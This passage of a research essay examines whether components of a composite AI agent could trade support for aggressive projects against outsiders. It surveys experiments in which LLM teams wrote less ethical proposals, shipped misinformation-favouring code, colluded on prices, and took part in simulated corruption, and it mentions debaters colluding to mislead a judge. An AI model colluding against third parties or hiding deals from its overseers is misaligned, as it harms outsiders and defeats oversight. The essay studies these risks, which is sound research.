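Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) present a more abstract theory in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They treat an agent as a probability distribution, which is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The agent gives higher probabilities to outcomes it favors. For example, a hungry agent would give a high probability to finding food. The agent's utility from an outcome is the logarithm of that outcome's probability. They chose this measure because language models are usually trained to increase the logarithm of the probability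 they give to the right text.

Lee and colleagues mainly combine agents using the logarithmic pool. For each outcome, they raise each member's probability to the power of that member's weight, multiply the results, and rescale them so that the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking a weighted average of the members' utilities and turning it back into probabilities. A member benefits from joining if its average utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

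Whether every member can benefit depends on the number of possible outcomes, and with only two it is impossible. Suppose one member gives outcome A a probability of 60 percent and another gives it 80 percent. With equal weights, the pool gives it about 71 percent. Both members favor A, so the first gains and the second loses. If they favor different outcomes, both lose, because the pool gives each member's favorite a lower probability than that member would alone.

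With three or more outcomes, some groups can benefit every member. Suppose two members are choosing dinner, and both strongly prefer to eat at home. The first has a small taste for Thai food and the second for Italian. With equal weights, they combine like this:

| Outcome | First member | Second member | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at home | 90% | 90% | 97.8% |
| Thai restaurant | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
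| Italian restaurant | 0.1% | 9.9% | 1.1% |

Joining raises each member's average utility from about −0.33 to −0.20, but the members achieve this by nearly giving up their separate wishes and concentrating on the one they share. Logrollers do the reverse when they carry out both of their separate projects. Either member could have done better alone by always eating at home, for a utility of about −0.11. The benefit of joining therefore depends partly on comparing the group with a member that sometimes picks outcomes it likes less.

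Lee and colleagues prove several other limits. If members average their probabilities, which is like drawing lots for who decides, none can benefit unless another loses. For some collections of agents, no choice of weights benefits every member. A member can also gain from joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, much as a ministry might gain from a coalition that hurts one of its departments. They also prove that if a combined agent can be divided into members that all benefit, so can any agent close enough to it.

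Any distribution without zero probabilities can provably be divided into as many different subagents as one likes. This makes the framework very flexible, but weakens its use as evidence that a real network has competing parts. One could divide the behavior of a chess program, a thermostat with some randomness, or a language model in the same way. Finding such a division would not show that the subagents existed separately inside the system.

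Lee and colleagues call it a "central hypothesis" that higher-level agents consist of interacting subagents with their own preferences, behavior and ways of learning. Their theorems describe what must be true if such components exist at the level of probabilities, but the proofs do not identify any component with a particular circuit or personality inside a trained model.

The same caution applies to their account of the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful seems to make it easier to bring out a hostile personality. In their model, if a helpful component gains weight while the overall behavior barely changes, either other helpful components must lose weight or an opposed one must gain it. They also prove that, for a small change, bringing out the opposed component and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than only strengthening the helpful one. Both results follow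 from the assumptions, but it is still a conjecture that they explain how actual chatbots behave.

Even if the hypothesis is right, the pool is another weighted calculation, and its components don't make promises to each other. Members of a logarithmic pool do have one power that factions have, because they can veto an outcome by assigning it zero probability. But they can't trade this veto for a favor, and the main theorems exclude zero probabilities.

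### Which systems could trade support

Parts of a system can trade only if they can change what they do in return for what another part does. A sum computed by an arbitrator is therefore not a trade, even when it produces the same projects as a trade would.

| System | Different objectives? | Does each part control something the others need? | Who makes the final decision? | Could the parts trade support? |
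|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-decomposition | Yes | No | The arbitrator | No |
| Orchestrator and workers | Usually not | Very little | The orchestrator | Unlikely |
| Agents for different people or departments | Often | Often | A shared superior, or nobody | Yes |
| Simulated moral parliament | Yes | Yes, votes | The delegates | Yes, by design |
| Perspectives in a model's reasoning | Opinions differ, but the reward is shared | Not clearly | The model's final answer | No sign of it |
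| Latent subagents in a network | Only if the hypothesis is right | Unknown | The network's computation | Not in the current theory |

Agents for different people or departments are the most realistic candidates, because companies already use them and nobody has to design them to bargain. They would still need a way to trust each other. Reid and colleagues observe that agents' identities are often temporary, and that threats such as dismissal don't work on them. A worker agent that exists for only one task can't return a favor later. Agents with lasting identities and memories could keep track of what they owed each other. Alternatively, software could carry out both halves of a deal at once, as when the students in Casella and Palfrey's experiment swapped ballots.

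## The argument that such parts could trade their way into aggression

Most trades between the parts of an AI system would harm nobody. If one department's agent lends another some computing time and gets it back on Friday, the company simply runs better. The argument that trading could lead to aggression depends on who gains and who pays. It has five premises:

1. The parts of a composite agent have different objectives, which last long enough for a favor to be worth returning.
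2. Each part can block or help the others' projects.
3. The parts can make bargains and keep them.
4. When the agent acts against outsiders, the gains go to one part, while the costs fall on the whole agent, arrive late or fall on the outsiders.
5. Nothing in the system charges each part for the total cost.

If all five are true, the parts will support one another's projects against outsiders, and the whole agent will act more aggressively than any part would choose. Aggression here means taking something from outsiders against their will, for example through a baseless lawsuit or a cyberattack.

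### Testing the premises

Developers often build the parts of a system from the same model and train them on the same reward. Parts with the same objective have no reason to trade, so this shared training could make the first premise false.

This objection is strong against subagents hidden inside a single network. Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* treats an AI's goals as subagents that are self-interested and aware of their situation, but Ngo admits that this is even more speculative than attributing such awareness to a whole AI. Training could also change these subagents without their consent. Ngo answers that AIs may come to influence their own training, for example by creating the data, but the whole AI would have that influence, and not obviously any one subagent. *Selection processes for subagents* looks for ordinary training conditions that might produce separate parts, such as tasks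 that divide into nearly independent pieces. Even then, the parts might differ only in their jobs and have no conflicting interests.

The objection is weaker against agents that share a model but have different instructions. In the experiments in *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), both agents ran on the same model, and they still did each other favors that could break absent teams' work. Common training may even make bargains easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent facing a near copy of itself might cooperate because it reasons that the copy will probably make the same choice. The paper discusses this as a way to avoid conflict, but two copies could use the same reasoning to return each other's favors in ways that harm someone else.

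The second premise seems doubtful because designers can retrain, replace or quickly delete a software module that gets in the way, whereas the Kaiser could not get rid of his navy.

But the company has to notice the problem, and it mostly judges modules by their results. In a scenario Hendrycks sketches, companies check an AI's decisions carefully at first, then stop after months or years without needing to correct any. He also expects agents with a loose constraint, such as "don't get caught breaking the law," to outperform agents that must never break it, because the loose constraint leaves more options. A company that replaces modules for poor performance might therefore replace a cautious legal module with one that approves more projects.

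Careers, budgets and constituencies also hold human factions together. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) treats promises between AI agents as cheap talk, because people can start and end agents at will. This is a serious problem for the third premise. But the paper also develops contracts that agents negotiate and carry out themselves, so enforcement could take the place of reputation.

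Ngo finds a similar difficulty inside a single mind, where a later, more capable version may want to break burdensome commitments that an earlier version made. He suggests that the later version might keep them because it wants its own successors to keep its commitments, though he leaves open whether this would work.

None of these proposals gives a module a constituency. If a government scraps a fleet, shipyard workers protest and their representatives vote against it. A company could turn off a module without facing such opposition, so coalitions of AI components should be easier to break up than human ones once someone notices them.

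Two examples from Hammond and colleagues illustrate the fourth premise. In the first, which is hypothetical, an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. This is slightly more convenient for the user but harms the restaurants and other diners. The second comes from research they cite on German gasoline stations, which began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised margins by 28 percent in markets with two competitors. Drivers paid for the higher margins, although the stations were not parts of one agent and the algorithms may not have traded anything.

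The consequences of aggression often come too late to affect the module responsible, even if they mean that aggression is rarely worthwhile for the company. Victims can sue, complain to regulators or stop doing business with the company, but a lawsuit can take years, and the company may reset the module's score every quarter.

Taken literally, the fifth premise leaves the parts no reason to trade. A module that bears none of the cost of a lawsuit has no reason to oppose it, so the legal module doesn't need to offer that module anything for its support. Logrolling requires each part to bear some of the cost of the others' projects, but much less than all of it.

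### Three modules and three rivals

Suppose a software company does business through one AI agent with three modules. The growth module wants to drive a competitor out of a market by selling below cost. The security module suspects a second company of spying and wants to break into its servers. The legal module wants to sue a third company over a doubtful patent.

Each project brings in 12 and costs the rival 10. The company credits the full 12 to the module that proposed the project. Retaliation costs the company 6 if it carries out one project, 15 if it carries out two and 30 if it carries out all three, because the rivals start to help one another. The company divides this cost equally among the three modules' scores.

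The company does best with two projects, which bring in 24 and cost 15. What it actually does depends on its rules:

| Rule | Projects | Modules' scores | Company's net gain | Rivals' losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The growth module decides alone | 1 | +10, −2, −2 | 6 | 10 |
| Each module has a veto | 3 | +2, +2, +2 | 6 | 30 |
| Each has a veto, and they can pay one another | 2 | +3, +3, +3 | 9 | 20 |
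| Majority rule | 2 | +7, +7, −5 | 9 | 20 |
| Each pays for the retaliation its project adds | 2 | +6, +3, 0 | 9 | 20 |
| Each also pays for the rival's losses | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

If each module has a veto, no project can go ahead on its own, because it would leave the other two modules worse off by 2 each. But all three modules accept a package of three projects. The company then fights three rivals, although any module in sole charge would have picked one fight and the owners would have picked two. This is the argument's conclusion in the weak sense.

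If the loss from retaliation turns out to be 45, every module ends at −3, which is the strong sense. Modules with vetoes would accept this only by mistake. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) describes one way a system could miss such a mistake. It proves that components with internally consistent probability estimates can still contradict one another if constraints link their estimates. For example, the growth module might estimate a 10 percent chance that the rivals will cooperate while the legal module estimates 60 percent, and checking either module alone would reveal no error.

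Under majority rule, two modules can approve each other's projects and leave the third with a loss. In this example, the number of projects they choose happens to be best for the company. But if two projects provoked retaliation costing 27, the two modules would still approve them and gain 3 each, while the third would lose 9 and the company as a whole would lose 3.

If the company charges each module for the retaliation its own project adds, the sponsor of the first project pays 6, the second 9 and the third 15. The third module would lose 3 by going ahead, so it doesn't. The modules no longer pay for one another's projects, so none needs to buy another's support. But the charge also gives every module a reason to attack first, when its project adds the least retaliation.

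Two rivals still lose 10 each under this rule. If they were too weak to retaliate, the charge would be zero and all three projects would go ahead. If the company also charges for the rivals' losses, even the first project costs its sponsor 16 and brings in 12, so nobody starts one.

### Could free bargaining remove the waste?

The economist Ronald Coase argued that if people have clear rights and can bargain without cost, they will reach an efficient outcome no matter who holds the rights at the start. If a factory's smoke does $50 of damage to a laundry and a filter costs $20, the factory will end up with a filter, and the law only determines whether the factory or the laundry pays for it.

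By the same reasoning, the modules should not settle for three projects. The third brings in 12 but adds 15 in retaliation, so two modules can each pay the other 4 to drop its project, which leaves all three at +3 instead of +2. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for the German coalition, because software modules could pay one another in credits. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* expresses the hope that AI agents will make bargains over such side effects practical across whole societies.

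Free bargaining removes this kind of waste, but the result is efficient only for those who take part. Two projects bring the company 9 and cost the rivals 20. The rivals would be safest if the modules couldn't bargain, since vetoes without deals would block every project.

By Coase's reasoning, the two targeted rivals would join the bargain too. They could pay the company 12 to leave them alone, which is more than the 9 it would gain by attacking and less than the 20 they would lose, so no attack would take place. But the modules could then profit by devising attacks just to be paid to drop them. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists this kind of extortion among the potentially disastrous failures of cooperation between AI systems. Some victims also could not take part in the bargain, such as a million drivers who each overpay slightly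 for gasoline and are too scattered to negotiate unless AI agents do it for them.

John Wentworth and David Lorell make a related objection in *Why Not Subagents?* A committee whose members all have vetoes can have gaps in its preferences, so that it will trade neither A for B nor B for A. It sometimes misses a gain that every member would have liked. Wentworth and Lorell argue that the members therefore have reason to make agreements that fill the gaps, and that these agreements would push the committee toward acting as one coherent agent. If they are right, the factions in a capable AI system would tend to merge.

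Wentworth had earlier argued the opposite. Nate Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* reconstructs a conversation between them about two traders, Alice and Bob, who receive two offers. In the first, Alice would lose one pepper and Bob would gain two mushrooms. In the second, Alice would gain three peppers and Bob would lose two mushrooms. Alice refuses the first offer and Bob refuses the second. Wentworth took this as evidence that a group of agents doesn't generally act like an agent, since accepting both would have left the pair two peppers richer. Soares replies that smart traders would accept both, and then Alice would give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper ahead.

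Soares adds a case in which Alice and Bob can't pay each other. They know they will receive one of two offers, with equal probability. Either Alice gains a million dollars and Bob loses one dollar, or the reverse. Before they find out which offer they will get, they should agree to accept either one.

That agreement is a logroll made in advance, because each member promises to accept a small loss so that the other can make a large gain. Now suppose each offer is a chance to attack a different rival. A committee whose members use their vetoes leaves both rivals alone, while a coherent committee attacks whichever rival it can. So coherence can make a composite agent more dangerous to outsiders, even though it rules out deals that the members know will hurt them all.

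The measure of benefit in Lee and colleagues' theory has the same limit, because a combination counts as good for everyone if every member gains. A reader of Ngo's essay praises the Persian and Roman empires as coalitions that respected their communities' customs, with the qualification "if you surrendered!" in a footnote.

It is also unclear how soon AI systems will become this coherent. Soares accepts that many existing systems are even worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding sure losses. He adds that agents can't combine from their preferences alone, because they also need a shared idea of a fair division. Until a team of AI agents has one, it may waste its own resources as well as harm outsiders.

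### Conflict between actors that are not unitary

Researchers who study conflict between AI systems often start by asking why states fight wars, which destroy things both sides value, instead of agreeing on the likely result. Clifton gives an example in which two countries dispute a territory that neither can divide. Suppose the territory is worth 100 to each country, the first has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. On average, war is then worth 50 to the first country and 30 to the second. If both trust the same war simulator, they can give the territory to the winner of a single simulated war. This is worth 60 and 40 on average, so both do better.

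The political scientist James Fearon gave three reasons why rational states might fight: they can't commit to keeping a settlement, they have private information and would gain by misrepresenting it, or they can't divide what they're fighting over. Since a simulator could solve the last problem, Clifton considers the first two more plausible. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies similar reasoning to a war between AIs and people. The two sides might disagree about their strength because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and they might not trust a settlement because those capabilities keep growing.

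These explanations mostly treat each side as one party, but a composite agent could fail to settle even with perfect information and enforceable promises. In the example of the three modules, settling the patent lawsuit might save the company money but take away the legal module's 12. If the settlement needs that module's approval, the module may block it, much as Tirpitz blocked naval deals with Britain. Clifton concedes that powerful AI systems may not act like rational agents, and that a system that includes people or was trained by evolutionary methods may follow a complicated mix of decision rules. But rational modules can also fail to agree on a settlement, so an actor's internal structure matters even when its parts are rational.

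The argument that trades between an AI's parts could produce aggression doesn't seem to have a standard published version, though most of its pieces have appeared in print. Hendrycks describes conflicting goals inside one system and delegates who trade votes, but in his example the trade protects people. Hammond and colleagues discuss collusion, in which AI systems cooperate in ways that harm a third party, and separately warn that new goals can emerge when harmless systems combine. Ngo describes subagents that bargain, but hopes that AIs that keep bargains with their past selves will also treat humans well. The argument's five premises connect these ideas to Snyder's coalitions.

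### Changing the rules

A company could avoid internal trading by giving every module the same score, based on the total result. The modules would then have no separate projects to promote, but the company would find it harder to tell which module was doing its job. Alternatively, it could keep separate scores and charge each module for the costs it adds. Someone would have to estimate those costs, though, and the module that has the most information about a project would have an incentive to understate them. If the company waited to see the real costs, it might have retired the module by then.

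Another remedy is to have someone responsible for the company's total profit approve the complete list of projects. In the example, that person would cancel the third project but approve the other two, unless the company also held that person responsible for harm to the rivals.

Ngo suggests setting clear boundaries between subagents' responsibilities, partly because organizations become dysfunctional when everyone weighs in on every decision. Boundaries would also leave modules with no approvals to trade, but they wouldn't help if each module could then attack a rival by itself. With two projects under way, the third module would score −5 if it stayed out and +2 if it joined, so all three projects would still go ahead, this time because of a commons problem.

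A company could also add a module that has no projects of its own and reports suspicious deals to people. Ngo points out that a subagent loyal to humans might gain influence over the others because it could warn humans about them. The other modules would have little to offer it, as long as the company didn't reward it for keeping projects on schedule.

Detecting trades among an agent's parts would require a way to recognize a coalition. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) develops a framework for judging when a group of agents behaves like a single agent, and what goal it appears to pursue. One proposed use is in AI debate, a safety method in which two AI systems argue against each other to help a judge find the truth. The method depends on the debaters remaining opponents, because a pair that traded concessions could mislead the judge together.

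## Experiments with groups of language models

Researchers can put several language models in a team, give each a role and count how often the team harms someone. Several such experiments test part of the argument about composite agents, but none appears to test all of it. They examine, for example, whether models use a veto sensibly, or whether they keep up an arrangement that hurts people who aren't present.

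### Teams that share a goal

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, asked whether a team of well-behaved models behaves as well as a single one. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks. In ten, a simulated consulting firm wrote a proposal for a client, and its managers, specialists and interns emailed one another. Each client's request was based on a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against companies. One bank, for example, wanted higher lending profits and pointed out that poor and minority customers often brought in the most revenue. In the other two tasks, a project manager divided a programming job among coding agents, who had to get one another's approval.

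A panel of models graded the consulting proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics. The ethics grade measured how well a proposal followed the published principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better on business value, but single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics. Single agents refused more jobs, and refusals got very high ethics grades. Without the refusals, the ethics gap was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them found a similar difference, though only one person rated each proposal.

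In one response to the bank, an agent working alone refused to target vulnerable customers and suggested clearer loan terms and financial education instead. It scored 2 for business and 7 for ethics. A team recommended concentrating on zip codes where household incomes were below $45,000, and scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics. Some of the team's agents had raised ethical concerns, but the team responded only by adding a plan to document the bank's reasons in case regulators asked.

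Shen and colleagues found two main causes in the transcripts. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and an agent asked only for a financial projection rarely considered whether the whole plan was acceptable. Teams also stopped emailing agents that refused to take part and sent their work to agents that were still cooperating, so the final proposal was less likely to be a refusal.

Logrolling requires that each part can block or help the others' projects. An objector in this consulting firm could complain but had no veto, so nobody needed to offer it anything. The agents also shared a goal and had no projects of their own to trade support for. A team can therefore treat outsiders worse than a single agent would even when no logrolling occurs, so researchers can't infer a trade from the harm alone.

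Peer approval did not solve the problem in the programming tasks. In one run, an agent on a team building a news recommendation system asked a colleague to approve a script that favored misinformation. The colleague had written a more balanced method but approved the script anyway. In one example, the team promised in its documentation to minimize misinformation, but its code put the articles most likely to be false at the top. Misinformation made up 88 percent of its recommendations, compared with 20 percent for a single agent. This looks more like a mix-up between agents than a decision to trade accuracy for views.

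Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consulting teams of 3 to 16 agents, and the ethics gap between teams and single agents did not depend strongly on team size, roles or lines of communication. With a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting tasks and in a hospital task where agents decided which patients to treat for sepsis. In the news task, teams and single agents both improved, but the gap stayed the same.

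The effect also depends on who made the model. Claude Sonnet 4 had a large gap between single agents and teams, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini had no consistent one. Single GPT-4.1 agents already scored low on ethics, and GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send their emails in the right format. So working in a team makes some models behave worse on some tasks, and better training can remove much of the difference.

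Discussion can change a group's choices even when its members don't divide the work. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) reports that models in pairs or groups of three more readily endorsed harming some people for the greater good than single models did.

### Three representatives and one offer

Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, gave the parts separate objectives. One language model played three representatives, each in separate calls and each with instructions to get the most for its own group. In the main games, one representative requested a plan, another chose the only offer, and all three voted. If anyone voted no, every group received a fallback payoff. One game had these payoffs:

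| Plan | Proposer's group | Requester's group | Third group | Groups that gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, requested | 51 | 58 | 60 | 3 |
| 2, offered | 77 | 33 | 71 | 2 |
| 3, fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| 4 | 57 | 47 | 50 | 3 |

The proposer offered plan 2, which was best for its own group. That plan would have given the requester's group 9 points less than the fallback, so the requester voted no and everyone got the fallback. Plan 4 would have given the proposer's group 16 points more than the fallback, and all three groups had reason to accept it.

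Plan 2 also had the highest total, 181 points against 169 for plan 1. If the groups could have transferred points, the proposer could have given away 10 of its 36 extra points, and everyone would have gained. The game didn't allow transfers, so the veto protected the requester but blocked the plan with the highest total.

Ali had earlier compared voting rules in 12 games with conflicting interests, played by GPT-4.1 with two versions of the messages. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all at one group's expense. Only two passed under unanimity, and both were good for everyone. The theory of vote trading predicts both results.

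The main experiment used Qwen3-Next-80B and 60 games. Two copies of the proposer faced each game, and one of them also saw how many groups would gain under each plan. Seeing these counts raised the number of agreements that benefited everyone from 6 to 31. Two of the four plans always benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time. Without the counts, the model did far worse than chance because it kept proposing the plan that was best for itself.

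Across both versions, the representatives vetoed all 83 offers that would have harmed their groups and approved all 37 that helped everyone. These perfect records are less surprising because Ali chose this model after it had passed a test that included rejecting losing offers, and because each voter saw its own payoff next to the fallback. The games confirm that competent, well-informed parts with vetoes can avoid an outcome that leaves them all worse off, but they don't show how often parts would be that well informed.

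*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, found that more capable models more reliably avoided contracts that would leave them worse off. Even a very capable model might accept a bad deal if the losses came later and nobody had told it about them.

### Elections and offices inside one state

Ali's representatives voted once and had no chance to return a favor. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulated an economy over many tax years. Workers played by a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, decided how many hours to work, and a planner set their taxes. In one version, the workers elected the planner every year.

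In a run with three workers, two repeatedly elected each other. Their utility, a score that reflects income, effort and satisfaction with taxes, was about 8,000 each, and the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. This looks like a lasting exchange of support. It would be a logroll only if each had backed a planner it would otherwise have opposed, and the two may simply have liked each other's tax plans. The loss also fell on a member of the group rather than an outsider, so this was ordinary exploitation by a majority. In a run with 100 workers, the leadership changed almost every year.

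In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, Vedanta and Kumaraguru (2026) had models run the offices of one government, such as the Treasury, the central bank and Parliament, each with its own objectives and powers. The government followed one of three stylized templates, labeled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how concentrated power was and who oversaw it. Another model then looked for corruption in the transcripts, including abuse of authority and exchanges of favors.

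With GPT-5-mini, such corruption appeared in 75 percent of runs under the communist template, 30 percent under the socialist one and 42 percent under the federal one. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the figures were 10, 0 and 60 percent. Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of government usually matters more than the choice of model. But these two models were most corrupt under different templates, and one of the Qwen models was corrupt in every run under all three. The percentages also appear to rest on only about ten runs each. The results are stronger evidence that rules and models interact than that one matters more than the other.

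*Democracy-in-Silico* (2025) reports more encouraging results about rules. Its simulated legislators had hidden agendas, and some put their own power before public welfare. They did this less when they had both a written charter and mediated deliberation. Neither of these experiments on government measured aggression toward other states.

### Trading across issues

Language models can trade concessions, giving way on an issue that matters less to them in return for a gain on one that matters more. Negotiation researchers often call this logrolling. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) trained a model to do this in a game where two players divide three books, a hat and two balls. In one example, each book and ball was worth 2 points to the trained model and the hat was worth nothing. To its partner, the hat was worth 6 points, each ball 2 and the books nothing. If the model takes the books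 and its partner takes the hat, each has 6 points and only the balls are left to divide.

Giving away an unwanted hat is easier than supporting a project that harms one's own interests, and the exchange in this game harms nobody outside it. Both points also apply to *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), in which a hiring manager and a job candidate bargain over matters such as salary, vacation and start date. These games show that models can find an exchange, but political logrolling also requires other skills.

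*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulates the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. Agents for three parties negotiated an agreement covering 22 policy areas. The analysis labels 13.7 percent of the agreement's provisions as logrolling, but the label covers provisions that combine competing demands, which is closer to compromise.

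In a logroll, a party's demand enters the agreement unchanged even though its partners dislike it. About 44 percent of the provisions came unchanged from a party's manifesto. Some of these may have been part of a trade, but the labels don't record whether the other parties opposed them.

Van Mulders and colleagues trained each agent on its party's manifesto because they considered ordinary models too neutral and agreeable to stay partisan. This is some evidence against the premise that the parts of a composite agent will keep different objectives. Ali's representatives, however, needed only instructions to pursue their groups' interests. A numerical score may be easier for a model to stick to than an ideology, and companies often give their agents scores.

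The parts of a composite agent must also keep their bargains. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* found that models of various sizes did poorly on a bargaining task when the parties were in unequal positions. The departments of a real company seldom have equal stakes, so they may find it harder to trade than the identical factions in a simple example.

### Bargains at someone else's expense

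Experiments on price-fixing come closest to the premise that the agents gain while others lose. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language models set prices for competing sellers. Three patient agents, which gave a lot of weight to future profits, kept prices 36 percent above the competitive level. With four agents the figure was 11 percent, and with five it was 3 percent. A patient agent paired with a shortsighted one raised prices by about 10 percent. Language models competing with simpler learning programs could not keep prices up at all.

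If the same pattern holds inside a composite agent, collusion should be easiest among a few similar components that expect to deal with each other for a long time. But a seller can raise its price without anyone's permission, so high prices don't necessarily involve trading support. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) studies sellers that can talk to one another and describes an arrangement that looks more like an exchange, in which sellers divide up customers or regions and don't compete for each other's share.

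High prices don't prove that sellers have an agreement, either. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that agents may charge too much because they misunderstand the market. In a real cartel, a seller that undercuts the others can expect them to respond with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable. Researchers therefore have to test how the agents react when one of them undercuts the rest. Similarly, to identify logrolling, they have to test whether a part would withdraw its support if it stopped getting anything in return.

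### War games

Most war games with language models assign one model to each state. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) builds on an earlier study of this kind, and *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) examines how leading models reason in simulated nuclear crises. A game with one model per state can't test a theory about factions because it treats each state as a single actor.

Two older studies compared the decisions of simulated teams with those of human players, but neither was designed to study bargains inside the team. In NSI Cyber and Tech Center's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), GPT-4 played every member of an American national security committee, as well as the committee as a whole, in a scenario where Chinese forces were blocking help for a disabled American destroyer in the Taiwan Strait. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) had a simulated team run the American side of a Taiwan crisis.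 *From Script to Stage* (2025) gives the agents in its simulation of the Cuban Missile Crisis their own political stances, which is closer to Allison's picture of a divided government.

Goals can matter more than the number of players. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war in the first version, and again when one state had more tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that state to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game escalated to nuclear use. They ran each version only a few times, so they present this as a hypothesis, but it is still a useful warning that an experimenter can produce aggression just by writing an aggressive goal.

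Trades of support for attacks are most literal in the board game Diplomacy. As *DSGBench* (2025) explains, all units are equally strong, so a unit can't advance against another without support. A player can offer to support a neighbor's attack now in return for help with its own later. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play, and asks each model to record its agreements and whether it intends to keep them. Researchers could compare these recorded promises with the models' moves. But the players are rival powers, and they don't share the harm from retaliation as the parts of one state would. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) notes that the game is zero-sum, whereas a logroll can benefit everyone who takes part.

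### A direct test

No published study appears to have tested whether parts of one AI agent trade support for action against outsiders, but a direct test would not be difficult to build.

The company with three modules and three rivals could serve as the game, with the same payoffs as before, including a shared loss of 30 from retaliation if all three projects go ahead. Researchers could run it in several versions:

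| Version | Projects expected |
|---|---|
| One agent maximizes the company's total | 2 |
| One agent maximizes a single module's score | 1 |
| Three agents with vetoes vote on each project separately and can't make deals | 0 |
| Three agents with vetoes can propose packages | 3 |
| The same, but three projects provoke retaliation of 45 and the agents know it | 0 |
| The same, but the agents believe the figure is 30 | 3, leaving each agent at −3 |

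The most important comparison is between agents that can propose packages and agents that can't. If both groups attack all three rivals, trading isn't the cause, and the agents may just be agreeable, like the coding agent that approved its colleague's script. If only the agents that can propose packages attack all three, the result is an outcome chosen by no one in the weak sense. The version with mistaken beliefs would test the strong sense.

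Researchers should also test whether an agent's support depends on getting something back. After the agents reach a deal, the experimenter could copy the conversation and cancel the legal module's project in one copy. If the legal module was trading, it should now oppose the other two projects, because they would leave it at −5, but if it was only being helpful, it might keep supporting them. To test whether agents keep promises, the experimenter could have them vote on the projects one at a time, with and without a binding contract.

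Another version of the experiment should keep the modules' payoffs but remove the victims, so that the shared loss comes from wear on equipment instead of retaliation. Agents might accept all three harmless projects but refuse the harmful ones. That would suggest that training against harming people restrains agents even when they would gain from a trade, which the argument's five premises don't account for. Single agents in the consulting experiment sometimes refused profitable work, so this restraint is quite plausible.

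The instructions should avoid familiar roles such as an army and a navy. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of the state of the simulated world, apparently because the model was repeating history. A model that recognized Wilhelm's Germany might build a fleet for the same reason. League and Dawson estimate that a few hundred runs with one model would be enough for their proposed test of where escalation comes from. A test of logrolling would probably need more, because it has more versions and should include teams of different models as well as copies of the same one.
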